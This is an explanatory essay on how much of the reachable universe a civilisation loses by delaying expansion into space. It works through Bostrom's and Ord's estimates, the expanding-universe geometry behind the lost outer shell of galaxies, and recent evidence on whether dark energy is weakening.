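# Why delaying expansion into space costs only the far edge of the reachable universe

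## The question, and what can still be reached

The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so a signal or spacecraft that leaves today can reach some galaxies that a later one never could. A civilisation that hopes to settle other galaxies therefore loses access to some of them by setting out late. How much it loses and whether that is a reason to hurry are questions of both cosmology and ethics.

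The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that every second of delay loses about 10^29 potential human lives (a one followed by 29 zeros). Another philosopher, Toby Ord, estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that a year of delay loses about one part in five billion of everything the civilisation could ever have. Both can be right, because Bostrom's figure is an absolute amount and Ord's is a share of a total so large that even a tiny fraction of it is enormous.

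A civilisation that delays expanding into space loses little more than a thin outer shell of the galaxies it could have reached and a short stretch of time. On the simplest accounting, even a very long delay is therefore worthwhile if it slightly improves the chance of success. That accounting depends on assumptions about when the future ends, how its value grows, what is worth having and what happens during the delay, and some of them may well be wrong.

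### Where the 10^29 comes from

Bostrom starts with the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups and clusters that includes the Milky Way, and assumes it has about 10^13 stars. He supposes that an advanced civilisation could use the output of those stars to power computers that run human minds. One published estimate is that a single star could power 10^42 operations per second, while a human brain performs perhaps 10^17 or fewer. At those rates, the supercluster could support 10^38 minds at once. If each of them lives for a century, then each century of delay forgoes 10^38 lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10^28 lives per second, though the inputs are too rough for a factor of three to matter much.

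Bostrom gives a second estimate for readers who doubt that a computer could house a person. It assumes 10^10 biological humans around an average star, and so 10^23 in the supercluster, which means more than 10^13 lives lost per second. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 10^15. Bostrom also mentions an earlier, much larger figure of 10^46 lives per century, which Milan Ćirković derived from the rate at which entropy increases. He sets it aside because it assumes that a civilisation could use all of the lost entropy. He thinks it matters only that the numbers are huge, not exactly what they are.

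Bostrom's figures for the loss per second would be larger if he had not stopped at one supercluster. He stopped there partly because another civilisation is more likely to have settled part of a larger region first. Ord estimates that the whole region within our reach holds between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, at least a hundred million times as many as Bostrom counted. Using Ord's estimate in the same calculation would raise the loss per second by the same factor. But it would also raise the number of lives that the whole future could hold by that factor, so the share lost to a second of delay would not change.

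A made-up example shows the conversion. At Bostrom's rate, a year of delay means about 10^36 fewer lives. If the supercluster could sustain that rate for ten billion years, its future would hold 10^46 lives, and the lost year would be one ten-billionth of the total. The entry on astronomical waste at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, reaches the same fraction with a rule of thumb: the cosmos is about ten billion years old, so one should not expect in advance that cosmic processes will destroy much more than a ten-billionth of its potential each year. This is only a plausibility argument, since something old can still be about to fall apart. Ord's figure is better supported because it comes from the geometry of expanding space.

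Ord holds that the share lost to delay should guide decisions. A delay usually brings some benefit, such as better odds of surviving to the launch date, and better odds improve the prospects of the whole future. Comparing the benefit with the loss requires expressing both as fractions of that whole. Bostrom had already reasoned similarly from his own enormous number and concluded that safety matters far more than speed.

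### Why the number of reachable galaxies is finite

Cosmologists describe the expansion of space with the scale factor, a(t), which is the size of space at time t relative to its size today. It was close to 0 just after the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, equals 1 now, and will equal 2 when distant galaxies are twice as far apart as they are today. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Toby Ord (2021) works out the consequences of this expansion under the standard cosmological model. In that model, dark energy, an unexplained form of energy that fills space at a constant density, increasingly drives the expansion, and a(t) approaches exponential growth, doubling every 12 billion years.

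Gravity keeps planets, galaxies and clusters of galaxies from stretching as space expands. It will also hold the Milky Way together with the 54 other galaxies of its Local Group. Everything beyond the Local Group is receding from us.

Because expansion keeps changing the distances between galaxies, it helps to use comoving distance, which is ordinary distance divided by the scale factor. In these units, far-off galaxies stay put apart from modest motions of their own, like marks on a fixed grid that travellers have to cross.

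On that grid, light slows down. In a short time dt, a ray covers an ordinary distance of c·dt, where c is the speed of light, but a comoving distance of only c·dt/a(t). The larger a(t) becomes, the fewer galaxies the ray passes each year. Suppose, for simplicity, that a(t) doubled exactly every 12 billion years from today. The ray would then cover about 8.7 billion light years of comoving distance in the first 12 billion years, half as much in the next 12 billion, half as much again in the 12 billion after that, and so on for ever. These distances add up to about 17.3 billion light years, so the ray would never get further than that.

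Ord's full calculation gives 16.5 billion light years, a little less, because space is now expanding slightly faster, in proportion to its size, than it will in the long run. He calls the sphere of that radius around us the affectable universe, the region that a light signal sent from here now could ever reach. Using an estimate of the density of galaxies, he calculates that it contains about 17.5 billion of them, which he rounds to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty. That is less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe, which has a radius of 46.4 billion light years, so most of those galaxies are already out of reach.

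Galaxies more than about 14.4 billion light years away recede faster than light, but the affectable universe extends well beyond that distance. A ray of light aimed at a galaxy just past it can still reach the galaxy, because the expansion also carries the ray outward once it is on its way.

Everything so far applies to light. A ship that maintains a constant fraction of light speed covers that same fraction of the distance. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, a civilisation whose ships travel at a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter. Expansion gradually slows a coasting ship relative to the galaxies it passes, so to maintain its speed it would need continuous thrust, or a chain of shorter trips in which it accelerates again at the start of each.

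The sphere also shrinks over time, in comoving terms. In roughly 150 billion years, light leaving the Local Group will no longer be able to reach even the nearest neighbouring group. Ord reports other estimates of 100 and 175 billion years. From then on, a civilisation still at home could reach only the Local Group's 55 galaxies, out of the 20 billion it could have reached today.

These limits hold only if the standard model is right about dark energy. Physicists describe dark energy by a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density, and the standard model sets w at exactly −1. In 2021 Ord reported that the best measurements were within about 10% of that value. If w were somewhat above −1 but still below −1/3, the number of reachable galaxies would still be finite and his conclusions would change little. Above −1/3, there would be no limit to how many galaxies a traveller could eventually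 reach. Below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms, and delaying expansion into space would look much less attractive.

### Arriving while the stars still shine

A civilisation that runs on starlight gains little from reaching a galaxy whose stars have already gone out. Ord calculates that travellers at light speed could get to 50% of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years, 90% within 60 billion and 99% within 100 billion.

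The halving rule above roughly reproduces these dates. After t billion years, a light ray has covered a fraction 1 − 2^(−t/12) of the distance it will ever cover, and the share of galaxies within that distance is the cube of that fraction. This gives 56% after 30 billion years, 91% after 60 and 99% after 100. The first half takes so long because half of the galaxies in a sphere lie in the outermost fifth of its radius. Slower ships that hold a constant fraction of light speed follow the same timetable, because the radius of the sphere they can reach is proportional to their speed.

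Adams and Laughlin (1996), in *A Dying Universe*, estimate that the stellar era, the period in which ordinary stars still shine, will last about 100 trillion (10^14) years. This figure comes from two calculations, one based on the lifetimes of the smallest stars and one based on the supply of gas that forms new stars. Small stars burn their fuel slowly, and the smallest also mix their contents well enough to use nearly all their hydrogen, while a star like the Sun can use only part. A star with a tenth of the Sun's mass lasts about ten trillion years. At current rates, a typical disk galaxy would use up its gas in 5 to 15 billion years, but star formation slows as the gas thins out, and dying stars return some of their material. Allowing for both effects, Adams and Laughlin expect the gas to last between one and 100 trillion years.

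So a civilisation that left now could be in 99% of the galaxies it will ever reach after about 100 billion years, a thousandth of the stellar era. Even if the gas gave out after only one trillion years, the low end of the range, that would be just a tenth of the time available, and small stars would go on burning for trillions of years afterwards. Late arrivals would also still find plenty of starlight. Small stars brighten as they age, and Adams and Laughlin calculate that about a trillion years from now our galaxy will still shine with the light of some ten billion Suns, roughly a third of the output of a characteristic bright galaxy today. They were writing before astronomers discovered that the expansion of space is accelerating, but this has little effect on their estimates, which depend mainly on the fuel inside stars and the gas inside galaxies.

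### Delay, end dates, and two kinds of value

Here, a delay is the number of years by which departure for other galaxies is postponed. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Toby Ord represents the value of a civilisation at each moment as a curve over time, with the area under the curve as the value of its whole future. A delay shifts the rest of the curve to the right. Whether this cuts off any value at the end depends on what ends the civilisation's future.

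A fixed end date, which economists call exogenous, is set by outside events such as the stars burning out, so a delay does not move it. A moving end date, which they call endogenous, comes a set time after some stage of development, so a delay postpones it too. The essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of a technology so destructive that extinction follows soon after someone discovers it, whenever that happens.

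The loss from delay also depends on what a civilisation wants galaxies for. Flow value is what a place produces each year while someone occupies it, as when people live on the light of its stars. Stock value depends on how much matter and energy a civilisation secures, whenever it uses them. Bostrom's lives per second measure flow value, which is lost while nobody is there to use it. Ord's one part in five billion is the share of galaxies that pass out of range, which is a loss of stock value.

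## The outer shell of galaxies that a later departure misses

Light that leaves home today can eventually cover 16.5 billion light years of comoving distance, one light year more than light that leaves a year from now. The reachable region is a sphere, and its volume is proportional to the cube of its radius, so a year of delay shrinks that volume by an estimated one part in five billion.

### What a year of delay costs

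A civilisation that waits for a short time dt permanently loses the comoving distance c·dt/a(t) that light would have covered in that time, because nothing it sends later can overtake the light it could have sent earlier. The scale factor a(t) is 1 today, so waiting a year shrinks the reachable region's comoving radius by one light year. Once the scale factor has doubled, waiting a year will shrink that radius by only half a light year.

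Call the radius R. The sphere has a volume of (4/3)πR³ and a surface area of 4πR². If the radius shrinks by a small amount ΔR, the sphere loses a thin shell with a volume of about 4πR² × ΔR. The share of the sphere that this removes is

4πR²ΔR ÷ (4/3)πR³ = 3ΔR/R

If ΔR is one light year and R is 16.5 billion light years, the share is 3 in 16.5 billion, or 1 in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one in five billion.

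If galaxies fill the sphere evenly, one in 5.5 billion of them drops out of reach each year. The sphere holds 17.5 billion galaxies, so that is 3.2 a year, which gives Ord's figure of about three. Counting the galaxies in the shell gives the same answer. The shell is only one light year thick, but its surface is so large that it has the volume of about 3,400 cubes a million light years on each side. At Ord's density of 0.0009 galaxies per cube, it holds about three.

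An average of three galaxies a year pass out of reach, but the losses come in clumps because gravity holds many galaxies together in groups and clusters. A ray that can reach the near edge of a cluster can also cross the rest of it, so the whole cluster is lost together. Losing one like the Virgo cluster, which has around 1,000 galaxies, would equal about three centuries of average losses.

In absolute terms, each second of delay puts between 6,000 and 600,000 stars out of reach, based on Ord's estimate of how many are reachable.

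### Why the missed galaxies are all at the rim

If one ray of light leaves home today and another follows in the same direction a year later, the second stays one comoving light year behind the first for ever. This is because the comoving distance a ray covers in a given year depends only on the scale factor in that year, so both rays cover the same distance each year once they are on their way. The second ray therefore passes every galaxy that the first one passes, except those in the last light year of the first ray's journey.

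The same is true in every direction, so the missed galaxies form a shell at the outer edge of the sphere. All the galaxies inside that shell remain reachable, but the later ray arrives at each of them later, which is a separate disadvantage.

The galaxies in the shell are also those the civilisation would have reached last. The distance a ray of light has left to cover halves about every 12 billion years, and it takes 34 halvings to reduce 17 billion light years to one. Light sent today would therefore take roughly 400 billion years to enter the last light year of its range, about 300 billion years after it had reached 99% of the galaxies it can ever reach.

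A civilisation might care only about galaxies from which its travellers could still report back. Ord calculates that there are around 2 billion of these, all within about 8.2 billion light years, which is half the radius of the reachable universe. A year's delay shrinks this distance by half a light year, so the share of galaxies lost is again one part in 5.5 billion.

### How the loss grows with longer delays

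Ord gives a table of losses for delays of up to 150 billion years. The right-hand column below shows his figures recalculated from the same cosmological constants, with less rounding.

| Delay | Galaxies lost, according to Ord | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% | 0.018% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% | 0.18% |
| 100 million years | about 2% | 1.8% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% | 17% |
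| 10 billion years | about 80% | 83% |
| 150 billion years | about 99.9999997% | the same |

A delay of 100 million years reduces the reachable radius from 16.5 to about 16.4 billion light years. The volume falls to (16.4/16.5)³ = 0.982 of its original size, which puts 1.8% of the galaxies out of reach. A delay of a billion years loses 16.6%, which Ord rounds up generously to 20%. Space grows by about 7% during that wait, so light would have covered only 0.97 billion light years of comoving distance. Subtracting a full billion light years instead would leave a radius of 15.5 billion and give a loss of 17.1%.

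Unlike the other rows, the last row shows what the civilisation would keep, which is only the Local Group's 55 galaxies out of 20 billion, or 0.0000003%.

For short delays, the loss can be estimated by multiplying the yearly share by the number of years. A delay of five thousand years, about the length of recorded history, loses less than one part in a million. Ord puts the delay that loses 1% at 50 million years, and the unrounded figure is 55 million. Multiplying gives 18% for a billion years, which is close to the right answer, but an impossible 180% for ten billion years.

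The rule breaks down because each year's loss is a share of what is still reachable, and that remainder keeps shrinking. As space expands, the reachable radius and the distance lost by waiting a year shrink almost in step in comoving terms, though the radius hardly changes in ordinary distance. *The Long-Term Future of Extragalactic Astronomy* describes how this boundary settles at a fixed distance from us under exponential expansion, and Ord puts that distance at about 17.3 billion light years. The yearly loss is therefore always between 1 in 5.5 billion and 1 in 5.8 billion of whatever is still reachable.

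The number of galaxies within reach shrinks by a nearly constant share each year and halves in about four billion years. The shell that a later departure misses is thin for delays of up to tens of millions of years. A billion-year delay misses about a sixth of the galaxies, and a four-billion-year delay misses half, though the shell then covers only the outermost fifth of the original radius.

### Why the speed of the ships hardly matters

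Ships that maintain a fraction f of the speed of light can reach a radius of f × R, and a year's delay shortens that radius by f light years. The share of reachable galaxies lost is 3f/(f × R), which simplifies to 3/R and so is the same at any speed. The number of galaxies lost still rises with speed, because the number within reach is proportional to the cube of f.

| Speed of ships | Radius within reach (light years) | Galaxies within reach | Average loss | Share lost per year |
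|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | 16.5 billion | 17.5 billion | 3 a year | 1 in 5.5 billion |
| 10% of light speed | 1.65 billion | 17.5 million | 1 every 300 years | 1 in 5.5 billion |
| 2% of light speed | 330 million | 140,000 | 1 every 40,000 years | 1 in 5.5 billion |

A slow ship that coasts gets only about half as far as one that keeps its speed up. But its comoving range shrinks by almost the same percentage each year, so a ship that leaves a year late loses about the same share of the galaxies it could have reached.

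Very fast ships cannot get past the limit either, because they cannot outrun light. According to Heyl's *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, a crew whose rocket keeps accelerating could come close to the furthest reachable galaxies, but not go beyond them, within about 100 years of their own lives, because time on board passes more slowly.

The main exception to this independence from speed comes at the very end, when slower ships lose access to the neighbouring groups of galaxies sooner. Ord estimates that at 2% of light speed this happens in about 80 billion years instead of 150 billion.

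The reasoning fails for ships slower than about 2% of light speed. It depends on a larger sphere containing proportionally more galaxies, which is true only on scales of about 300 million light years or more. Matter is too lumpy on smaller scales, and some of the empty regions between superclusters are larger than 300 million light years. If a civilisation's ships could cover only 100 million light years and the edge of that range lay in a void, it might wait a very long time without losing anything, then lose a whole cluster at once. How much it lost by waiting would depend on how nearby galaxies were distributed.

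At even lower speeds, ships may be unable to leave the galaxy. The escape speed from the Milky Way at the Earth's position is about 0.2% of light speed. A civilisation that could not exceed it might never reach other galaxies, so it would not lose any by leaving later. Ord mentions possible ways around this, such as moving outwards in stages to places where the escape speed is lower.

All of these speeds are far beyond present technology. According to *Seven Novel Observational Tests of General Relativity (2022)*, a coasting object must start at more than 1% of light speed to get beyond the Virgo cluster, which is a hundred times faster than the chemical rockets launched so far. The even shell in the calculation applies to ships travelling at about twice that speed.

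### If dark energy is not constant

All these figures assume that dark energy stays constant, as in the standard model. The radius of 16.5 billion light years depends on how space will expand over hundreds of billions of years, so if dark energy behaved differently, both the radius and the share lost to a year's delay would change.

If the expansion permanently stopped accelerating and continued at a steady or falling speed, the shell would disappear. A ray would still cross less of the grid each year than the year before, but the total grid distance it crossed would grow without limit. Every galaxy would therefore remain within reach, and a ship that left late could get to all the same galaxies as one that left early. Heyl, like Ord, puts the threshold for this at a w of −1/3. Ord doubts that travellers would then have unlimited resources, since most matter may have decayed before they arrived,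 and other civilisations might have got there first.

If travellers had to arrive by a deadline, a later departure would again miss a shell of galaxies, but the shell could be a much smaller share of the galaxies within reach. Suppose the scale factor kept growing by the same amount each year as it does now, and travellers had to arrive before the end of the stellar era, 100 trillion years from now. Light could cover about 127 billion light years in that time. A year's delay would still reduce the radius by one light year, but this would remove only one part in 42 billion of the galaxies within reach.

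There is now some evidence that dark energy is weakening. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps millions of galaxies to measure how fast space was expanding at different times. It uses a characteristic spacing between galaxies, about 500 million light years today, as a ruler. In March 2025 the DESI team reported that its first three years of data, combined with other observations, fitted a changing dark energy better than a constant one.

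Physicists express the strength of such a result in standard deviations, written σ. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a 3σ discrepancy about once in 370 tries. The usual threshold for a discovery is 5σ. According to Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, a Czech news report, the 2025 result was 3.1σ when the team combined DESI's data with the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Adding observations of supernovae (exploding stars) gave between 2.8σ and 4.2σ, depending on the sample.

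The strongest of those results used supernovae from another project, the Dark Energy Survey, which later recalibrated them. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026) report in *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO* that this lowered the result's significance from 4.2σ to 3.2σ. They also tried five formulas for how dark energy might change and again got about 3σ with the recalibrated supernovae.

The DESI team's own update supports the same conclusion. In *DESI DR2 Results IV*, Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) find a preference for changing dark energy of 2.7σ when they combine their data with the microwave background, and 3.2σ when they add supernovae. They also measure the expansion about 11 billion years ago from how hydrogen gas absorbs the light of distant quasars. This new measurement agrees very well with constant dark energy and differs by about 2σ from the prediction of the best-fitting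 model of changing dark energy.

The apparent strength of the case also depends on the statistical method. *Supernovae Unite (2026)*, which merges two large supernova samples, reports 3.3σ by the standard test but only a weak preference by a Bayesian comparison, which penalises a model for extra flexibility. Live Science's *'The dream has come true'* reports that the full six-year results of the Dark Energy Survey fit both models equally well.

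Experts disagree about whether this effect is real. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, reports that the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans is convinced it is, while the cosmologist George Efstathiou is even more confident that the DESI team has misinterpreted its data. The published evidence is somewhat weaker than it looked in 2025, but it has not disappeared. The analysis of DESI's full five years of data is due in 2027. The European space telescope Euclid, built largely to study dark energy, should provide another test. The Euclid Collaboration (2026), in *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)*, describes the telescope's first major data release, which catalogues around a billion objects.

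Even a 5σ result would not settle whether the shell exists. The DESI analyses describe dark energy with the formula w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a), where w₀ is the value of w today and wₐ governs how it changes. They fit the formula to the past, when a was less than 1. With round numbers in the direction the data suggest, w₀ = −0.8 and wₐ = −0.6, the formula gives a w above −1/3 before space has doubled in size, and the acceleration ends. But w then keeps rising without limit, which is a good reason not to trust the formula that far ahead.

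*Did DESI DR2 truly reveal dynamical dark energy? (2025)* predicts that matter will again dominate the expansion in the distant future. It also questions whether the expansion is still accelerating, since several of the data sets, taken individually, suggest that the acceleration could have stopped. That argument is weak on its own, because each data set constrains dark energy much less than the combination does.

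If dark energy is fading, each year of delay probably loses less than one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies. The limit on how far travellers could go would either vanish or, if a weaker acceleration continued, move further out. In the second case, a light year would be a smaller share of the radius. The exception is a remote possibility that Schilling describes, in which gravity eventually takes over and the universe collapses. Travellers would have to arrive before the collapse, and the loss from waiting would depend on how soon it came.

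## The time lost in the galaxies that are still reached

A civilisation that leaves a year late reaches most of the galaxies still within its range several years late, and a few of them millions of years late. If it values galaxies for what people do there each year, it loses those years. Even so, almost all of the total loss comes from the handful of galaxies in the shell, because they stay empty forever.

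### A delay as a shift of the whole curve

Ord plots value per year as a curve, and a delay shifts this curve to the right. He fills the gap at the start with a flat stretch at today's level. If the end date is fixed, the last part of the curve, equal in length to the delay, falls after that date and no longer counts, while the rest still happens but later.

A delay therefore swaps a period at the final level for a period at today's level. If v₀ is the value per year today, vτ the value per year at the end and δt the length of the delay, then

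loss ≈ (vτ − v₀) × δt

Ord derives this for the opposite case, an "advancement", in which a civilisation reaches every stage of its development sooner. He covers delays by letting δt be negative.

Here is a made-up future that lasts five years, with its value in each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 29 |
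| A year late | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 20 |

The one-year delay reduces the total by 9 units, which is the final level of 10 minus the present level of 1. Now suppose the future lasts a thousand years and stays at 10 from year 4 onwards. The total rises to 9,979 without the delay and 9,970 with it. The loss is still 9 units, but it falls from 31% of the total to 0.09%.

A delay changes only the two ends of the curve, so neither the length of the future nor what happens in the middle makes a difference. If the civilisation went through a slump in year 500, a one-year delay would move it to year 501 without making it deeper. The formula is approximate because it treats the piece added at the start and the piece cut off at the end as rectangles. Ord calculates that if value changes by less than 5% a year, the formula gives the size of each piece to within 5% for shifts of up to a year.

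Under the formula, a delay loses no value if the final level equals today's, and it adds value if the final level is lower. The formula assumes that the civilisation never makes up the lost time. Ord also considers shifts that wear off, for which the level at the date the effect ends replaces the final level. A civilisation that fell a year behind but caught up while its value per year was still modest would lose much less than one that stayed behind until the end.

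The method requires that value can be added up and assigned to dates. Ord also counts a good year as equally good whenever it happens, whereas economists usually give later benefits less weight. He thinks there are sound reasons to discount money this way, since it is worth less to richer people, but not wellbeing itself.

### Applying the curve to galaxies

Suppose every settled galaxy produces one unit of value a year from the day travellers arrive, and everything ends 100 trillion years from now, when the last ordinary stars fade. The civilisation eventually holds 17.5 billion galaxies, so its final level is 17.5 billion units a year. Today's level is close to zero by comparison. Under Ord's formula, a year's delay therefore loses 17.5 billion units, or one year's value from every galaxy. The whole future is worth about 17.5 billion × 100 trillion units, so the delay loses 1 part in 100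 trillion of it.

That is far smaller than the one part in 5.5 billion that drops out of reach. The two figures differ because Ord's formula applies to a curve that moves sideways without changing shape, and in an expanding universe the shape changes too. A civilisation that leaves a year late reaches fewer galaxies, so its curve levels off slightly lower. It also arrives at most of the galaxies it still reaches more than a year late.

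### Why a year's wait can cost centuries

Davis and Lineweaver, in *Expanding Confusion*, set out the standard equations for how light travels through expanding space. The comoving distance χ (the Greek letter chi) between home and a galaxy is the sum of the small steps c·dt/a(t) that light covers on the way there:

χ = c ∫ dt/a(t), from departure to arrival

This distance is the same for a late traveller as for an early one. Leaving later by a short time δt(departure) removes c·δt(departure)/a(departure) from the start of the sum. To make up for this, the traveller has to arrive later by a time δt(arrival), which adds c·δt(arrival)/a(arrival) at the end. The two amounts must be equal, so

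δt(arrival) = δt(departure) × a(arrival)/a(departure)

The scale factor is the size of space relative to its size today, so it is 1 now. If a civilisation could leave now but waits a year, it arrives later by a number of years equal to the scale factor on arrival.

Comparing two rays of light sent a year apart gives the same result. The second ray stays one comoving light year behind the first, but a comoving light year gets longer as space expands. If space has grown fivefold by the time the first ray arrives, the second is five ordinary light years behind and arrives five years later. Since it left only one year later, its journey takes four years longer.

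The arrival delays below were calculated by applying the ratio to Ord's values for the expansion rate and contents of the universe, for travel at light speed. Ord does not calculate these delays himself.

| Destination | First arrival, in years from now | Size of space on arrival | Arrival delay from a one-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virgo cluster, 50 million light years away | 50 million | 1.0035 | 1 year and 1 day |
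| Halfway to the rim (12.5% of galaxies are nearer) | 12 billion | 2.1 | 2.1 years |
| Median galaxy (50% are nearer) | 27 billion | 5.1 | 5.1 years |
| 90% are nearer | 58 billion | 30 | 30 years |
| 99% are nearer | 98 billion | 310 | 310 years |
| 99.9% are nearer | 138 billion | 3,100 | 3,100 years |

The rule that space doubles every 12 billion years gives roughly the same answers. Light takes 27 billion years to reach the median galaxy, which is a little over two doublings, and 98 billion years is about eight. Ord rounds the 27 billion years up to 30 billion, when space will be six times its present size, so the delay at the median galaxy is five or six years depending on the rounding. The choice of cosmological constants matters even less. Davis and Lineweaver's slightly different values put the rim at 15.9 billion light years instead of 16.5 billion, but the delay at the median galaxy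 is still 5.1 years.

Delays grow in the same way for slower ships that maintain a constant speed, because their speed cancels out of the ratio just as the speed of light does. If they leave a year late, they also reach the median galaxy within their range about five years late. The gap between early and late arrivals stops growing once travellers are inside a cluster, because clusters do not expand.

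### Evidence from exploding stars

Astronomers can observe the same stretching in light reaching us. If two flashes leave a distant galaxy a day apart, they reach the Earth more than a day apart, and the interval has again grown by the same factor as space did while the light travelled. Expansion stretches the light's wavelength by this factor too, which gives astronomers a separate way to measure it. They write the factor as 1 + z, where z is the redshift. According to Ord, events in galaxies at the edge of the affectable universe appear to us about three times slower than they really were.

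White, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program*, tested this with 1,504 type Ia supernovae. These explosions of white dwarf stars make good clocks because they all brighten and fade over about 70 days. Individual durations vary by up to 20%, but the most distant supernovae in the sample should appear to last 2.2 times as long as they really did. The team assumed that the observed duration grows as (1 + z) to some power b, which should be 1 if expansion stretches durations as expected and 0 if there is no stretching.

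White and colleagues first divided the time axis of each supernova's record by (1 + z) to the power b, and found that the records lined up best when b was close to 1. They then compared each supernova with a composite of others whose light had been emitted at similar wavelengths, since these explosions last longer in red light than in blue. This gave b = 1.003, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.005 and a systematic uncertainty of 0.010. The second estimate is more precise but less independent, because they had already assumed the stretching when they built the composites, and they describe that method as a consistency check.

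Stretched durations alone do not prove that space is expanding. Davis and Lineweaver point out that special relativity predicts exactly the same effect for galaxies flying apart through a space that does not expand. In such a space, light would eventually catch up with every galaxy, so there would be no rim. Davis and Lineweaver rule out this alternative using the brightness of supernovae at various redshifts, which disagrees with it by 23σ.

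Supernova observations confirm the ratio for light that has already arrived, over a period in which space roughly doubled in size. A delay of 310 years near the edge of the reachable universe depends on the same ratio and on a forecast that space will grow 310-fold in the next 98 billion years. If dark energy is fading, space will grow less in that time and the delays will be shorter.

### Adding the two losses together

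The flow value lost to a year's delay can now be totalled in galaxy-years, where one galaxy-year is one galaxy occupied for one year. This still assumes that each galaxy produces the same value every year until a fixed end 100 trillion years from now. Ord does not make this calculation either, though all the inputs are his.

| | Galaxies | Years lost in each, on average | Galaxy-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
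| Never reached | 3.18 | 99.6 trillion | 317 trillion |
| Reached late | 17.5 billion | 73 | 1.3 trillion |
| Total | 17.5 billion | | 318 trillion |

The galaxies in the shell lose slightly less than 100 trillion years each because even travellers who left on time would have taken more than 400 billion years to reach them. Those few galaxies still account for 99.6% of the loss.

The whole future contains about 17.5 billion galaxies × 100 trillion years of galaxy-years, and 318 trillion galaxy-years is one part in 5.5 billion of that, the same as the share of galaxies that drops out of reach. Losing one year in every galaxy would be a loss of only 17.5 billion galaxy-years, about 18,000 times less than 318 trillion.

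The average delay is 73 years, although half of the galaxies are delayed by about five years or less, because a very small number near the rim are delayed far longer. Without the outermost 1%, the average is 13 years. Close to the rim, galaxies ten times nearer the edge are a tenth as numerous but are delayed ten times as long, so each tenfold step toward the edge adds roughly seven years to the average. There are about ten of these steps between the middle of the sphere and its last light year.

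At the very edge, arriving late is almost the same as never arriving. The three or so galaxies just inside the missing shell are typically reached more than 10 billion years late, and those just outside it can never be reached.

### Counting by date instead of by galaxy

Comparing how much the civilisation holds on a chosen date, with and without the delay, gives the same total more quickly than following each galaxy through time. It also explains why the two shares match. The civilisation's frontier is a sphere that spreads outwards at light speed. If it left a year late, the frontier is one comoving light year further in on that date and on every later one, so at any moment the civilisation lacks a shell of that thickness at its current frontier.

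If r is the comoving radius of the frontier in light years, the missing shell is a share 3/r of what the civilisation would otherwise hold. This share starts high and falls as the frontier advances:

- After 12 billion years, r is 8.2 billion and the missing share is 1 in 2.7 billion.
- After 27 billion years, r is 13.1 billion and the missing share is 1 in 4.4 billion.
- After 100 billion years, r is within half a percent of its limit, and the missing share is 1 in 5.5 billion.

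The first 100 billion years are a thousandth of the time available. For the other 99.9 trillion years, the civilisation holds nearly everything it will ever hold, except for an outer shell of about three galaxies. The loss is therefore very close to the number of galaxies in that shell multiplied by the remaining time.

Setting a fixed end date hardly affects the size of the shell. Davis and Lineweaver's equation for the furthest distance light can reach has an upper limit for time, which they set to infinity for a universe that expands for ever. Replacing infinity with 100 trillion years shortens the distance by far less than the width of an atom, because light makes almost no further progress across the grid after the first few hundred billion years.

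This way of counting also doesn't require galaxies to produce the same value every year. The missing share is never below 1 in 5.5 billion, so dimming stars could not bring the loss below that figure as long as they dimmed at the same pace everywhere. They also would not raise the loss much unless most of the value came in the first few tens of billions of years. The share lost would also be larger if the future ended early, because travellers would still be on their way.

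### What expansion does to Ord's formula

Ord distinguishes shifting the curve sideways from lowering it by the same proportion throughout, which he calls a "diminution". Leaving late into expanding space does both, shifting the curve about a year to the right and lowering it by one part in 5.5 billion.

This description would be exact if the universe's expansion were exactly exponential. Travellers who left a year from now instead of today would then follow the same timetable one year later, but every comoving distance they could cover would be smaller by the same percentage, so they would settle a slightly smaller sphere. The universe's expansion is only approaching that pattern today, so the description is slightly off for the early part of the curve.

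For a diminution, Ord's formula is

loss = (proportion by which the curve drops) × (average level) × (duration)

The loss from the diminution grows with the length of the future, unlike the loss from a sideways shift. If the stars lasted 200 trillion years instead of 100 trillion, the loss from the diminution would double from about 318 trillion galaxy-years to 636 trillion, while the loss from the shift would still be 17.5 billion. As a share of the total, the loss from the shift would halve and the loss from the diminution would stay the same.

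The balance between lost time and lost galaxies stays roughly the same for longer delays. A civilisation that waited 100 million years would reach the median galaxy about half a billion years late. Losing 100 million years in every galaxy would reduce its future by one millionth, while losing the shell of galaxies it could no longer reach would reduce it by 1.8%.

If a civilisation's travellers were going to move at close to light speed anyway, it cannot make up this lost time later, as it might after a slow decade in science or industry. But if the ships it could have sent on time were slow, faster ones that left later could overtake them, and waiting might then increase the number of galaxies it reached.

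## How the end date and the pattern of growth change the cost

The figure of one part in 5.5 billion is based on the assumptions that the future ends when the stars burn out, 100 trillion years from now, and that every settled galaxy produces the same value each year until then. If the end came sooner, a year's delay would lose a larger share of the total value. If value grew by a steady percentage every year until the end, the share lost would be vastly larger. If waiting a year also postponed the end by a year, the civilisation would still lose some galaxies but no time.

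### The rule for a fixed end

Suppose the future ends T years from now, on a date that a delay does not move. Suppose also that a civilisation leaving today would produce a total value proportional to some power of T:

V = C × T^k

Here C is a constant and k describes how steeply value builds up. A civilisation that leaves a year late has T − 1 years instead of T. When T is large, this reduces the total by a share of about

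k/T

With 100 years left and k = 3, for example, the rule gives a loss of 3%, and the exact loss is 1 − (99/100)³, or 2.97%. The rule leaves out what people produce at home during the year of waiting, which is tiny compared with the output of many galaxies.

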